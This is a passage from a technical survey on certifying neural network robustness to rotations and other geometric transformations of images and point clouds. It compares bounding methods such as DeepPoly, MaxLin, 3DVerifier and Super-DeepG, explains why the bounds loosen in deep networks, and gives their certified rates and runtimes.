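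They also plotted the average distance between the neurons' lower and upper limits after each of the nine layers, using DeepPoly's bounds. On a logarithmic scale, the distance starts to grow sharply after the max pooling layer. The growth comes from the linear layers that follow, which add up hundreds of features whose upper bounds have lost their dependence on θ, so the errors accumulate instead of canceling. The pooling itself doesn't widen the intervals, because the interval of a maximum is never wider than the interval of the input with the highest upper limit.

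The new bound also helps with images. On a digit classifier with two max pooling layers, it raised the certified rate from 72.8% to 79.0% for pixel noise of 0.005 and from 33.3% to 38.3% for noise of 0.01.

### A formula instead of a hull

Later bounds for max pooling avoid the convex hull altogether. *Tightening Robustness Verification of MaxPool-based Neural Networks via Minimizing the Over-Approximation Zone* (2022) introduced Ti-Lin, which chooses the planes with the least volume between them. Xiao, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Towards General Robustness Verification of MaxPool-based Convolutional Neural Networks*, observed that max pooling usually follows an activation function, so they wanted a plane that is tight for the two operations together. Their method, MaxLin, needs only the two highest upper limits. Let a be the input with the highest upper limit, and let u_b be the second-highest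 upper limit:

```
y  ≤  u_b  +  (u_a − u_b)/(u_a − l_a) · (a − l_a)
```

If l_a is at least u_b, input a is always the maximum, so the bound is a. Otherwise, the formula follows from the fact that no other input exceeds u_b, so y is at most max(a, u_b). This function is a ReLU with its kink moved from 0 to u_b, and the formula is the usual upper line that joins its two ends. For the example above, it gives 0.25 + 0.75x₂, the same plane that 3DCertify computes from the hull.

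The two methods can differ when there are more inputs. Xiao and colleagues compared them on PointNets from the 3DCertify project. They let every coordinate of every point shift independently by up to 0.005, rather than rotating the objects. The percentages appear to be shares of the correctly classified objects.

| Points | DeepPoly | Ti-Lin | 3DCertify | MaxLin | 3DCertify time | MaxLin time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
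| 16 | 72.7% | 74.0% | 74.0% | 74.0% | 18 s | 11 s |
| 32 | 54.9% | 58.5% | 58.5% | 64.6% | 35 s | 18 s |
| 64 | 32.6% | 36.0% | 40.7% | 47.7% | 96 s | 37 s |
| 128 | 4.5% | 2.3% | 11.4% | 14.8% | 207 s | 86 s |
| 256 | 1.1% | 1.1% | 4.5% | 4.5% | 495 s | 200 s |

MaxLin certifies at least as many objects as 3DCertify at every size and takes about half the time. On one of the eleven image networks in the same paper, though, 3DCertify certified robustness to slightly more pixel noise.

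All four methods certify almost nothing at 256 points, and the formula shows why large clouds are difficult. The slope of the plane is proportional to the gap between the two highest upper limits, and this gap tends to shrink as the object gets more points. If a lies in [0, 1] and u_b is 0.95, the slope is 0.05, so the plane is almost the same as the constant it was meant to replace.

A better choice of plane would not help much. At the corner of the box where a is highest and all other inputs are lowest, the maximum is u_a. At the opposite corner, it is at least u_b. A sound plane must be at least as high as the maximum at both corners, so its height at the center of the box, halfway between them, must be at least (u_a + u_b)/2. For limits of 1 and 0.95, that is 0.975.

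This argument treats the inputs as independent, but the points of a rotating object share one angle. Suppose a feature has the value 0.5 + θ at one point and 0.45 + θ at another, with θ between −0.2 and 0.2. The first value is always larger, so the maximum is exactly 0.5 + θ. But the two intervals, [0.3, 0.7] and [0.25, 0.65], overlap, so comparing only their limits does not establish this. MaxLin's formula then gives 0.675 + 0.125θ, which has an eighth of the correct slope. A verifier could avoid this loss of precision by back-substituting the difference between the two values, which is 0.05 at every angle, but that would take an extra back-substitution for each competing point and each feature.

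### T-Nets multiply two uncertain quantities

The complete PointNet also has a T-Net before the shared network. The T-Net is itself a small PointNet that takes the whole cloud as input and outputs a 3 × 3 matrix A. PointNet multiplies every point by A to try to turn all objects into the same pose. A second T-Net does the same for the points' features, with a much larger matrix. An extra term in the training objective keeps this larger matrix close to orthogonal, so that multiplying by it loses little information.

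A verifier can handle multiplication by fixed weights exactly, but the entries of A are not fixed. When the object rotates, the T-Net sees a different cloud and outputs a different matrix. The new x-coordinate of a point is

```
A₁₁·x + A₁₂·y + A₁₃·z
```

and in each product both factors depend on θ. Even if each factor had perfect linear bounds, the product would be quadratic in θ. Lorenz and colleagues left T-Nets out because linear-bound verifiers had no efficient bounds for them.

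Mu, Ruan and colleagues (2022), in *3DVerifier*, took bounds for products from earlier work on Transformers, whose attention layers also multiply two uncertain quantities. For p in [l₁, u₁] and q in [l₂, u₂], the bounds are:

```
l₂p + l₁q − l₁l₂   ≤   pq   ≤   u₂p + l₁q − l₁u₂
```

They follow from multiplying out (p − l₁)(q − l₂) ≥ 0 and (p − l₁)(u₂ − q) ≥ 0, where no factor is negative. The lower plane is too low by exactly (p − l₁)(q − l₂), which can be as large as the product of the two interval widths. The bounds are therefore tight when both factors are nearly fixed and can be loose when both vary a lot.

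Even if a T-Net always turned the object back by exactly θ, the verifier's bounds would still allow the aligned point to move. Rotation takes the point (1, 0) to (cos θ, sin θ), and its x-coordinate after alignment is cos θ · cos θ + sin θ · sin θ, which is 1 at every angle. For θ within 0.2 radians either way, the planes above put this coordinate between about 0.84 and 1.04, a looser range than the 0.92 to 1.04 from plain interval arithmetic. In a real network the bounds on A would be wider still, because they would already have passed through the T-Net's own layers.

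To save time, Mu and colleagues combine forward and backward bounding. At each multiplication, they write the bounds directly in terms of the network's inputs. For later layers, they back-substitute only as far as the multiplication, then use those bounds to get to the inputs in one step. Verification took about as long with T-Nets as without them.

T-Nets are worth certifying because they can make a network more accurate. Mu and colleagues report training accuracies of 81.3% for a 13-layer network with T-Nets and 74.1% for a network of the same depth without them. The gain depends on the rest of the network, since Lorenz and colleagues reached a test accuracy of 85.7% without T-Nets.

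### A flaw in 3DVerifier's rule for the maximum

Mu and colleagues also replaced the bound for max pooling, but the rule in their paper is not sound. Under this rule, the maximum is at most the input with the highest upper limit. In the example with x₁ in [−1, 0.25] and x₂ in [0, 1], that input is x₂. At x₁ = 0.25 and x₂ = 0, the maximum is 0.25, but the rule puts it at 0 or less. If the program follows the paper, its results for networks with max pooling are not proofs.

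Some of those results are implausibly large. For a small network with T-Nets, max pooling and 64 points, the average certified shift is 0.554 per coordinate, about half the radius of an object under the standard scaling. Suppose two objects from different classes are both certified for this shift, and their points can be paired so that no coordinate differs by more than 1.108 within any pair. Both objects can then move halfway toward each other and become the same cloud. The network gives that cloud only one label, so at least one of the certificates must be false. Most pairs of objects should allow such a pairing.

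The comparison with 3DCertify uses networks with average pooling and no T-Nets, which avoids this problem because an average is linear and needs no relaxation. On a nine-layer network with 64 points, 3DVerifier certified shifts of 0.0044 on average, and 3DCertify certified 0.0034. 3DVerifier took 9 seconds per attempt, and 3DCertify took 92.

### Which networks and which transformations

None of the later linear-bound verifiers extends 3DCertify's rotation results to a new architecture. MaxLin runs inside 3DCertify and could handle rotations, but Xiao and colleagues report PointNet results only for independent shifts. Other methods cover more kinds of network because they don't compute layer-by-layer bounds. Chu and colleagues use randomized smoothing, which certifies a classifier from its predictions on many randomly transformed copies of the object. *Certified L2-Norm Robustness of 3D Point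 Cloud Recognition in the Frequency Domain* (2025) presents FreqCert, which classifies many partial versions of an object, each drawn from a different band of its frequency spectrum, and takes a majority vote.

| Method | Networks | Certified changes |
|---|---|---|
| 3DCertify | PointNet without T-Nets, for classification and part segmentation | Rotation, shear, twist, taper, combinations; independent shifts |
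| MaxLin | PointNet without T-Nets | Independent shifts |
| 3DVerifier | PointNet with T-Nets, but with an unsound rule for max pooling | Independent shifts |
| TPC (Chu and colleagues) | Smoothed version of a point cloud classifier | Rotation, shear, twist, taper |
| FreqCert | Majority vote over several kinds of network | Shifts of limited total size |

Many newer networks also compare each point with its neighbors. PointNet++, the successor to PointNet, groups points that are close together. A rotation preserves distances, so the groups should stay the same and a verifier could treat them as fixed. A twist or shear changes distances, so it can move a point from one group to another. This changes the calculation abruptly, and the bounds for ReLUs, maxima and products do not cover such a change.

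Another approach is to design the network so that rotation cannot affect it, for example by computing its features only from distances and angles between points. If the invariance is exact, the design guarantees robustness to rotation without any bounds. *Do We Still Need Rotation-Invariant Architectures?* (2026) compares ten point cloud architectures on data from five domains. Rotation had no statistically detectable effect on two rotation-invariant designs, RIConv and RIConv++. But the rotation-invariant networks were among the least robust to noise in four of the five domains. Their invariance also does not protect against shear, twist and taper, which change the distances between points.

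## Why the bounds grow loose in deep networks

DeepG3D and Taylor3D left 41.3% of the correctly classified objects uncertified for rotations of ±5° about three axes, although the network has no known errors on them. The reason may be loose bounds, meaning bounds that are far from the true extreme values. Some looseness arises at the input, and the network adds more because each layer works with ranges that earlier layers have already widened.

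### Where the looseness comes from

The two planes that bound each pixel or coordinate leave a gap between them. Over narrow parameter ranges this gap is small, averaging about 0.005 for DeepG's pixels and measuring less than 0.0002 for Taylor3D on a point rotated by ±1°.

Small gaps add up because the verifier lets each pixel move between its planes independently. Suppose a neuron sums 784 pixels with weights of 0.05 or −0.05, and each pixel's planes are 0.01 apart. At a given angle the neuron has a single value, but the verifier puts every pixel on whichever plane makes the sum largest or smallest, which gives a range of width 784 × 0.05 × 0.01, or about 0.39. In the real image some pixels lie near their upper plane and others near their lower one, so much of this error would cancel.

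Every unstable ReLU then adds a gap of its own, even if the enclosure of the input is exact. The upper line is furthest from the ReLU's graph at z = 0, where the distance is

```
gap at zero  =  −l·u / (u − l)
```

For a ReLU input in [−1, 1], the gap is 0.5, and it doubles if both limits double. The gap is much smaller when the interval lies mostly on one side of zero. For example, the interval [−0.1, 1.9] is as wide as [−1, 1], but its gap is 0.095.

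### How one gap widens the next

A network that finds the largest of several numbers between 0 and 1 shows how these gaps compound. It compares the numbers in pairs, then compares the winners, like a knockout tournament. Each comparison takes one ReLU, because max(x, y) = y + ReLU(x − y). In the first round x − y lies in [−1, 1], so the upper line gives

```
max(x, y)  ≤  y + ½(x − y + 1)  =  ½x + ½y + ½  ≤  1.5
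```

The true maximum is 1, so the verifier now believes that each winner lies in [0, 1.5]. The difference between two winners m and m′ then appears to range over [−1.5, 1.5], and the gap at the next ReLU grows from 0.5 to 0.75:

```
max(m, m′)  ≤  ½m + ½m′ + ¾  ≤  2.25
```

This bound is 1.25 too high. Of that, 0.5 comes from the first round and 0.75 is new, and the new part would have been only 0.5 if the verifier had known the winners' true range. The bound grows by half in every round, while the true maximum stays at 1:

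| Numbers compared | Rounds | Interval arithmetic | Linear bounds | ReLU gap in the last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 2 | 4 | 2.25 | 0.75 |
| 8 | 3 | 8 | 3.38 | 1.13 |
| 1,024 | 10 | 1,024 | 57.7 | 19.2 |

(Verifiers avoid this particular explosion in PointNet by bounding max pooling as an operation of its own.)

The widened ranges also make more ReLUs unstable. Suppose a later neuron computes ReLU(m − 1.2). Since m never exceeds 1, this neuron is always off and should need no relaxation. But the verifier computes a range for m that reaches 1.5, so it treats the ReLU as unstable and encloses it between two lines that are up to 0.24 apart. Later weights scale this error, so a weight of 3 turns 0.24 into 0.72.

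### The barrier for one neuron at a time

DeepPoly and CROWN bound each unstable ReLU from below with one line, while the triangle relaxation uses two. In the tournament, adding the second line does not change the bounds, because the upper lines cause all of the error. This leaves open how much the second line helps on trained networks.

Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) measured this directly in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*. They used the triangle for every unstable ReLU and solved the resulting problem exactly instead of by back-substitution. That takes two linear programs per neuron, to find l and u, and then one more for each rival class. The experiments used more than 22 years of processor time on a cluster of 1,000 machines. They compared the results with a fast method by Eric Wong and Zico Kolter, which bounds each ReLU with one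 line above and one below, as CROWN does. They also ran an attack, which gave an upper limit on how many images could be robust, and an exact verifier with a limit of one hour per image.

The table gives some of their results for pixel noise on MNIST, converted from error rates into shares of all test images. The networks have one or two hidden layers.

| Training | Hidden layers | Noise | Attack finds no error | Exact verifier | Triangle, solved exactly | Fast bounds |
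|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2 | 0.02 | 89.9% | 86.5% | 73.6% | 64.9% |
| Ordinary | 2 | 0.03 | 79.6% | 51.3% | 34.3% | 24.2% |
| On attacked images | 2 | 0.1 | 84.1% | 65.6% | 38.4% | 28.7% |
| On attacked images | 1 | 0.1 | 88.5% | 69.2% | 39.9% | 32.5% |
| For tight linear bounds | 2 | 0.1 | 86.6% | 85.6% | 82.8% | 81.7% |

In the third row, the best possible relaxation of individual ReLUs certifies about ten percentage points more images than the fast bounds. The exact verifier certifies at least 27 points more than that relaxation, and it ran out of time on some of the remaining images. So most of the shortfall comes from relaxing each ReLU separately, and a better choice of lines cannot remove it. The last row differs because the training procedure kept the bounds tight.

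Salman and colleagues also searched for the largest noise level that each method could certify, using ten images from each dataset. On MNIST, the certified level for ordinary and attack-trained networks was 1.5 to 5 times smaller than the level at which an attack succeeded. On CIFAR-10, it was 1.5 to 2 times smaller for all networks. They call this limit the convex relaxation barrier. They also proved that a popular alternative, bounding the margin through its dual optimization problem, has the same limit.

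Their experiments used pixel noise, but the barrier does not depend on the shape of the input set. It comes from relaxing the network's ReLUs one at a time, so it also applies to rotated inputs, however tight the planes from DeepG or Taylor3D are.

### No network computes a maximum exactly under the triangle

Many networks compute the same function, but choosing a different one does not always avoid the barrier. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (Baader, Müller and colleagues, 2023) proves that no finite ReLU network that computes max(x, y) has exact triangle bounds on every box of inputs. This is surprising because the true maximum over a box is trivial to find, since it occurs at the corner where both inputs are largest.

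The proof uses a small neighborhood of a point where x = y. A finite network has finitely many kinks, so one can choose the point and neighborhood such that each ReLU either switches exactly along the line x = y or doesn't switch at all. Baader and colleagues show that in this neighborhood, a single layer of the form b + vx + wy + α ReLU(x − y) can replace the network without loosening its triangle bounds. The only layer of this form that computes the maximum is y + ReLU(x − y), the formula from the tournament, and its bound on the unit box is 1.5.

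For any piecewise linear function of a single input that only rises or only falls, there is a network that computes it and for which interval arithmetic gives exact bounds. With DeepPoly or the triangle relaxation, such networks also exist for convex functions, which may fall and then rise. These results don't make rotation by a single angle easy to certify, because they show only that suitable networks exist, and a verifier has to work with the network it is given.

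### Considering several inputs or neurons together

The 1.5 arises because the upper line depends only on the difference x − y. At x = y = 1 this difference is 0, so the line allows the ReLU to output 0.5, just as it does at x = y = 0. If the verifier looks at x and y separately, it can use another upper bound:

```
ReLU(x − y)  ≤  1 − y        because x ≤ 1 and y ≤ 1
max(x, y)    ≤  y + (1 − y)  =  1
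```

This bound is exact, so every winner in the tournament keeps its true range of [0, 1] and the error no longer compounds. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) develops inequalities of this kind, which relax a ReLU together with the weighted sum it takes as input. A fast verifier using them certified more inputs than any method that relies on the triangle relaxation could.

Other methods relax several ReLUs of a layer jointly. In the small network from DeepPoly's inventors, p = a + b and q = a − b for inputs a and b in [−1, 1], and back-substitution gave ReLU(p) + ReLU(q) ≤ 3. But |p| + |q| is at most 2, and a joint relaxation that includes this fact can use the exact bound ReLU(p) + ReLU(q) ≤ 2. Relaxing each ReLU separately cannot give this bound, since each one alone can reach 2. Joint relaxation doesn't help with the formula for max(x, y), however, because it has only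 one ReLU.

Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, asked whether joint relaxations could remove the looseness altogether if computing time were no object. They proved that they cannot, even if the verifier computes the tightest convex enclosure of each entire layer. Their example has two inputs in [−1, 1] and a first layer with two ReLU outputs, u₁ and u₂. The outputs can be (2, 0) or (0, 2), but never (1, 1). The rest of the network computes

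```
|u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1|
```

which is at least 1 for every output that the first layer can produce. But (1, 1) is the midpoint between (2, 0) and (0, 2), so every convex set that contains those two points contains it as well. At (1, 1) the expression is 0, so the verifier cannot prove a lower bound above 0. Multiplying the last layer's weights by 1,000 turns this error of 1 into an error of 1,000.

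Considering several layers at once does not remove the problem either. Mao and colleagues show that for any fixed share of the layers below 100%, say 90%, and any chosen limit, there is a network on which the error exceeds that limit. They construct it by inserting layers that pass their inputs on unchanged, until the two parts of the network that need to be considered together are too far apart to be covered at once. The result also holds for smooth activation functions such as tanh, and the paper includes computer-checked proofs.

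A convex relaxation can therefore be tight on many networks but not on all of them. Getting exact answers on every network requires an additional step, such as splitting the problem into pieces. When a verifier splits on unstable ReLUs, the tightest whole-layer relaxation never needs more pieces in the worst case than a single-neuron one, and in one example it needs exponentially fewer. But the whole-layer relaxation takes very long to compute for a large network, so the saving is mostly theoretical so far.

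### Depth alone does not decide the outcome

Error does not always compound as it does in the tournament. If it did, certification would be hopeless beyond a few layers. In 2019, Balunović and colleagues certified rotations of ±2° on two residual networks, which were large networks to certify at the time. Residual networks are deep networks with shortcuts that carry a layer's input past the next layers. The certified rates are shares of the CIFAR-10 images that were correctly classified.

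| Network | Neurons | Training | Accuracy | Certified with intervals | Certified with DeepG | Verifier time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-Tiny | 312,000 | On attacked images | 83.8% | 1.3% | 91.1% | 528 s |
| ResNet-18 | 558,000 | On interval-style bounds (DiffAI) | 40.2% | 77.8% | 82.2% | 1,652 s |

The same paper's four-layer CIFAR-10 network, which has 45,216 neurons, had a certified rate of 54.2% for rotations of ±2° combined with a shear of ±2%. This task is harder than ResNet-Tiny's because it has two parameters, so the rates aren't directly comparable, but ResNet-Tiny's depth evidently did not prevent a much higher rate. In the experiments by Salman and colleagues, the network with one hidden layer was almost as hard to certify as the one with two.

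How loose the bounds become depends on how many ReLUs are unstable and how much the later weights grow or shrink their gaps. A narrow range of θ keeps the inputs to many ReLUs on one side of zero, where they add no error. Small weights can also shrink an error faster than new gaps replace it. If the tournament network halves every winner before passing it on, the true maximum after ten rounds is 0.001 and the computed bound is 0.056. The bound is still 58 times too high, but the error is small enough that it would rarely change the sign of a margin.

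The size of the margin matters too, since looser bounds can still certify a network that separates its classes widely. Training affects both the margin and the looseness of the bounds, which probably explains the difference between the two rows better than depth does. DiffAI trains a network to have tight bounds, so even intervals certify most of the inputs that ResNet-18 classifies correctly, but this training also lowers its accuracy. ResNet-Tiny was trained without bounds, and almost all of its certificates depend on the linear bounds from DeepG.

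### Telling looseness from a real failure

Running an attack on the same images narrows down the effect of looseness, which can only account for images with neither an error nor a proof. Balunović and colleagues did this for one MNIST architecture with several kinds of training, using 100 random shifts of up to two pixels in each direction as the attack:

| Training | Errors found | Certified | Undecided |
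|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 52.0% | 12.0% | 36.0% |
| With shifted images | 4.0% | 46.5% | 49.5% |
| With shifted images and pixel noise | 1.0% | 77.0% | 22.0% |

The ordinary network's low certified rate is mostly due to real errors, and tighter bounds could not raise it above 48%. Training with shifted images removed nearly all the errors the attack could find, but half the images remained undecided, which suggests that the bounds are loose. Looseness explains at most this undecided share, because the attack's 100 random shifts can miss an error.

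For point clouds, the usual comparison is with an attack by Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *On Isometry Robustness of Deep 3D Point Cloud Models under Adversarial Attacks*. Lorenz and colleagues cite its 95% success rate for rotations of up to ±2.81° about three axes, but that figure belongs to a version of the attack that also distorts the object. The pure rotation attack divides the range of angles into boxes, learns which boxes produce the most errors, and makes up to 100 attempts per object, concentrating on those boxes. The stronger attack starts from the best rotation found and then adjusts all nine entries of the rotation matrix, with a penalty for departing from a true rotation. The success rates on PointNet, as shares of correctly classified objects, are very different:

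| Range about each axis | Rotation only | Rotation and distortion |
|---|---|---|
| ±2.81° | 5.5% | 95.5% |
| ±5.6° | 18.0% | 98.2% |
| ±11.25° | 69.5% | 99.8% |
| ±22.5° | 98.2% | 99.9% |

Zhao and colleagues measure distortion by the largest relative change in any squared length. In the smallest range, this averaged 0.356 among distorted objects. That is not negligible, since it means stretching an object by about 16% or squashing it by about 20% in some direction. An attack that does this is irrelevant to a certificate for rotations.

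The rotation-only results fit 3DCertify's certified rate of 58.7% at ±5° much better. If the two networks were equally robust, roughly 18% of the objects would be real failures at about this range and a little under a quarter would remain undecided. But the networks differ. Zhao and colleagues used 2,048 points per object, while 3DCertify mostly used 64, and its version of PointNet has no T-Nets. To find out how much of the uncertified 41.3% is due to looseness, one would have to run the rotation attack on 3DCertify's network.

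Even a complete verifier such as VENUS, which analyzes the network exactly, cannot always determine whether the network is robust to the transformations. Its counterexample may be an input in the enclosure that no transformation produces.

Batten and colleagues ran VENUS on 50 MNIST images and a network with two layers of 256 ReLUs, for shears of up to 0.2. With one line on each side of every pixel's curve, VENUS proved 20% of the images robust and returned counterexamples for the other 80%. With two lines on each side, which enclose fewer extra images, it proved 26% robust and returned counterexamples for 74%. So for at least three images, the counterexample found with one line on each side was not a sheared version of the digit, because the network correctly classifies every sheared version in the tested range.

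A tighter enclosure can also increase the number of counterexamples, because the verifier finishes more often. On a six-layer network with rotations of up to 15°, the share of images with a counterexample rose from 12% to 32%, while the share that timed out at 30 minutes fell from 88% to 66%.

Checking a possible counterexample takes one run of the network. The verifier's solution includes a value of θ, so one can transform the original image by that θ and see how the network labels the result. A wrong label proves that the network fails at that θ, but a correct label leaves the image undecided, since the network may still fail at some other θ.

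## Splitting the range and tightening the input bounds

If one pass over the whole range of θ can't certify an image, splitting the range into smaller pieces and certifying each one may still work. Most of the certified rates for DeepG and 3DCertify already depend on such splitting. Neighboring pieces share an endpoint, so no angle is left out.

### Why narrower pieces give tighter bounds

A short stretch of a curve is closer to a straight line than a long one. For the example pixel from the DeepG paper, any single lower line is at least 0.21 too low at θ = 0.4. Splitting the range there allows a separate line on each side, and the left line passes within 0.01 of every sample and the right line within 0.03. Where the curve is smooth, halving a piece divides the gap between the line and the curve by about four. At a kink the gap only halves, but a kink affects only the piece that contains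 it.

Narrower pieces also leave fewer ReLUs unstable. Suppose the input to a ReLU rises steadily from −0.95 to 1.05 as an object turns from −20° to 20°. Over the whole range the ReLU is unstable, and its upper line is about 0.5 too high at zero. With 2° pieces, the ReLU is always off or always on in 19 of the 20 pieces, so it adds no error there. In the remaining piece, its input runs from −0.05 to 0.05, and the upper line is only 0.025 too high at zero.

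Splitting also leaves fewer images in the enclosure that no rotation in the range produces. With 2° pieces, each convex set only has to contain weighted averages of nearly identical images, and the union of these sets need not be convex. Splitting can therefore succeed where a single pass over the whole range would fail for any choice of lines. As a piece shrinks to one angle, the bounds approach the network's actual scores at that angle. If the margin is positive at every angle, splitting the range finely enough will prove this, given exact arithmetic and enough time.

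Splitting the range only works because a rotation has so few parameters. With pixel noise, each of the 784 pixels in an image of a digit varies independently, so halving every pixel's interval would produce 2^784 boxes, or about 10^236.

### What splitting costs

The verifier must run separately on each piece, and each additional parameter multiplies the number of pieces. The table assumes 2° pieces and one minute per run. One minute is near the lower end of the time 3DCertify needed for a 64-point cloud.

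| Range | Pieces per axis | Verifier runs | Time per object |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±60° about one axis | 60 | 60 | 1 hour |
| ±5° about three axes | 5 | 125 | 2 hours |
| ±60° about three axes | 60 | 216,000 | 150 days |

The runs are independent, so a thousand machines could finish those in the last row in under four hours, but that covers only one object. Halving the width of the pieces doubles the number of runs for one axis and multiplies it by eight for three axes.

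A program can use fewer verification runs by starting with wide pieces and splitting in two only those where the proof fails. It can also run the network at the middle of each failed piece. If the label is wrong there, the input is not robust and further splitting cannot help.

### Several lines per pixel

Batten and colleagues argue against relying on splitting, because a precise verifier takes too long to run once per piece. They enclose the inputs more tightly instead and run the verifier once. Each pixel gets several lower lines and several upper lines (planes, if θ has two parameters), and its value must satisfy all of them:

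```
max(lower line 1, lower line 2)  ≤  p(θ)  ≤  min(upper line 1, upper line 2)
```

Their experiments use two lines on each side. To find the lower pair, they first fit a single upper line and split the range at the sample furthest below it. For each part, they then fit a lower line that is as close as possible to the samples in that part but stays below every sample in the whole range. Staying below every sample keeps the enclosure convex. A Lipschitz search on each part then bounds the largest violation, as in DeepG, and lowering the lines by that bound makes them sound. They find the upper pair the same way, with upper and lower swapped.

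For the example pixel, DeepG's upper line before correction is 1.02 − 0.25θ. At θ = 0.7 it gives 0.85, but the true brightness is 0.44. A second upper line through the samples at 0.5 and 0.7, 1.665 − 1.75θ, removes this error. A second lower line doesn't help at θ = 0.4, where every lower line is at least 0.21 too low. Adding lines can at best produce the convex hull of the curve, while splitting the range can give tighter bounds than the hull. According to Batten and colleagues, two lines are most useful for curves with a single sharp bend. When a curve has many bends and large swings, the two lines become nearly parallel and the second adds little.

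DeepPoly and CROWN use one lower and one upper bound per neuron, so they cannot use the extra lines directly. Batten and colleagues pass the lines to VENUS, which solves a mixed-integer linear program, meaning a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. A standard way to write a ReLU r = max(0, z) with l ≤ z ≤ u in this form uses a variable a that is either 0 or 1:

```
r ≥ 0,    r ≥ z,    r ≤ u·a,    r ≤ z − l(1 − a)
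```

With a = 1 these conditions force r = z, and with a = 0 they force r = 0. The description is exact, but the solver may have to try both values of a for many ReLUs. Letting a take any value between 0 and 1 would give the triangle relaxation.

Batten and colleagues tested both kinds of bounds on 50 MNIST digits with a time limit of 30 minutes per digit and no splitting of θ. These are the shares of digits that VENUS proved robust for a network with two convolutional layers:

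| Transformation | One line per side | Two lines per side |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation, 10° | 20% | 48% |
| Shear, 0.2 | 18% | 50% |
| Scaling, factor 1.3 | 0% | 10% |
| Shift, 0.15 | 0% | 32% |

The second line at least doubled the rate in every row. The average time per digit also fell, for example from 1,447 to 1,044 seconds for rotation, because VENUS reached a positive bound sooner. On a small network with two layers of 256 ReLUs, the second line raised the rate only from 26% to 28% for rotations of 5° and made no difference for scaling and shifts. The ranges in these tests were so small that a single line already fit the curves well.

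For the same reason, extra lines add little when θ is already split. In Batten and colleagues' version of the DeepG test on rotated digits, which uses ten pieces, the second line raised the certified rate from 90.8% to 92.9% of correctly classified images. In a test on rotated and sheared photographs, which uses four pieces, the second line raised the rate from 65.0% to 66.0%. Durand and colleagues later extended the method to camera motion and reported speedups of up to 89% and bounds up to 7% tighter.

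### Super-DeepG: the same lines without the search

Cohen and colleagues instead split the range into many narrow pieces, with one lower and one upper line for each. Super-DeepG makes this computationally practical by replacing DeepG's linear program and step-by-step search with formulas.

The formula for the line starts from the fact that the best lower line touches at least one sample. Let sample k have angle θₖ and brightness pₖ. A line through this sample has only its slope A left to choose, and every other sample j limits the slope:

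```
A  ≤  (pⱼ − pₖ)/(θⱼ − θₖ)      for every sample j to the right of k
A  ≥  (pⱼ − pₖ)/(θⱼ − θₖ)      for every sample j to the left of k
```

The average gap is smallest when the line is as high as possible at the average sampled angle. If sample k lies to the left of the average, the best choice is therefore the largest permitted slope, and if it lies to the right, the smallest. Super-DeepG repeats this for every sample and keeps the line with the smallest average gap. (The paper's printed formula swaps the two cases, which must be a misprint. For the leftmost sample it would require slopes to samples even further left.)

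The five samples of the example pixel have an average angle of 0.38. From the sample at 0.1, the slopes to the other four are −0.10, −0.20, −0.48 and −0.90, so the largest permitted slope is −0.90. This gives 1.07 − 0.90θ, the line that DeepG finds by linear programming. The sample at 0.7 gives the same line. The three samples in the middle give no valid lower bound, because any line through one of them rises above another sample.

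The line still needs a correction for the angles between samples. Super-DeepG divides the piece, of width h, into N equal cells and computes the violation at the center of each. The correction is the largest of these violations plus L · h/(2N), where L is the Lipschitz constant. The last term corresponds to DeepG's tolerance ε, so N = L·h/(2ε) cells are enough to match DeepG's precision. The largest L for the MNIST digits was 29 per radian, which requires about 250 cells for 1° pieces and a tolerance of 0.001. DeepG's search evaluates fewer angles but must run its steps in sequence, so Super-DeepG finishes much sooner despite doing more arithmetic. In practice, Super-DeepG computes a separate L for each cell, which reduces the correction.

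Cohen and colleagues ran both methods on the networks from the DeepG paper, at the same precision. The certified rates are shares of all test images, and the times are per image and include running the verifier.

| Images and transformation | Piece size | DeepG certified | Super-DeepG certified | DeepG time | Super-DeepG time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, rotation ±30° | 1° | 98% | 98% | 211 s | 0.40 s |
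| MNIST, rotation ±30° | 6° | 86% | 86% | 48 s | 1.14 s |
| CIFAR-10, rotation ±10° | 1° | 65% | 65% | 2,390 s | 7.58 s |
| CIFAR-10, scaling ±1% | 1% | 69% | 75% | 248 s | 0.83 s |
| MNIST, shift ±1 in each direction | 0.2 | 98% | 98% | 461 s | 1.34 s |

The first row shows the largest speedup, a factor of 526 at the same certified rate. The formulas alone account for only part of this factor, because the hardware differed and DeepG ran more slowly here than its inventors had reported. But the formulas also make it possible to use a graphics processor effectively, which is difficult with DeepG's search.

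Cohen and colleagues used 1,000 samples and 14,500 cells for the 6° pieces, which is why these took longer than the 1° pieces. With ten samples, the time drops to 0.13 seconds and the certified rate stays at 86%.

### Wide pieces with two lines or narrow pieces with one

On the rotated digits with 6° pieces, the piecewise bounds certify 91% of all test images, compared with 86% for Super-DeepG. The piecewise bounds take 28.3 seconds per image. With 1° pieces, Super-DeepG takes 0.40 seconds and certifies 98%, which is every digit that the network gets right without rotation.

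Cohen and colleagues took the piecewise figures from the earlier paper because they could not run VENUS, so the two times come from different machines. They also had no results for piecewise bounds on 1° pieces. The comparison therefore shows only that a fast method with narrow pieces makes the second line unnecessary on this task, not that a second line is useless.

Super-DeepG also works on larger images. Cohen and colleagues tested it on TinyImageNet, which contains color photographs in 200 classes, using a network that had not been trained to withstand geometric transformations. For rotations of up to 5° either way, they certified 18% of all test images in 3.73 seconds each. The network classifies 59% of the images correctly without rotation, so they certified about three in ten of those. They certified 36% of all test images for scaling by up to 2%, and 48% for shearing by up to 2%.

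The rotation result used 500 pieces per image, each 0.02° wide, which is 50 times narrower than the pieces used for CIFAR-10. The paper reports no attack on the uncertified photographs, so it is unclear how many of them the network misclassifies at some angle.

### Why this may not carry over to many parameters

These results strongly support splitting the range when a transformation has one parameter. Cutting the pieces in half at most doubles the work, graphics processors can handle many pieces at once, and no MNIST images remained undecided. Cohen and colleagues also tested shifts, which have two parameters. These needed 100 boxes per digit but took only 1.34 seconds.

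With three or more parameters, several steps of the computation take longer. If a TinyImageNet photograph needed 500 intervals along each of three parameters, there would be 125 million boxes to check. Super-DeepG now takes about 7 milliseconds per interval. Even if it took no longer per box, one photograph would take more than ten days.

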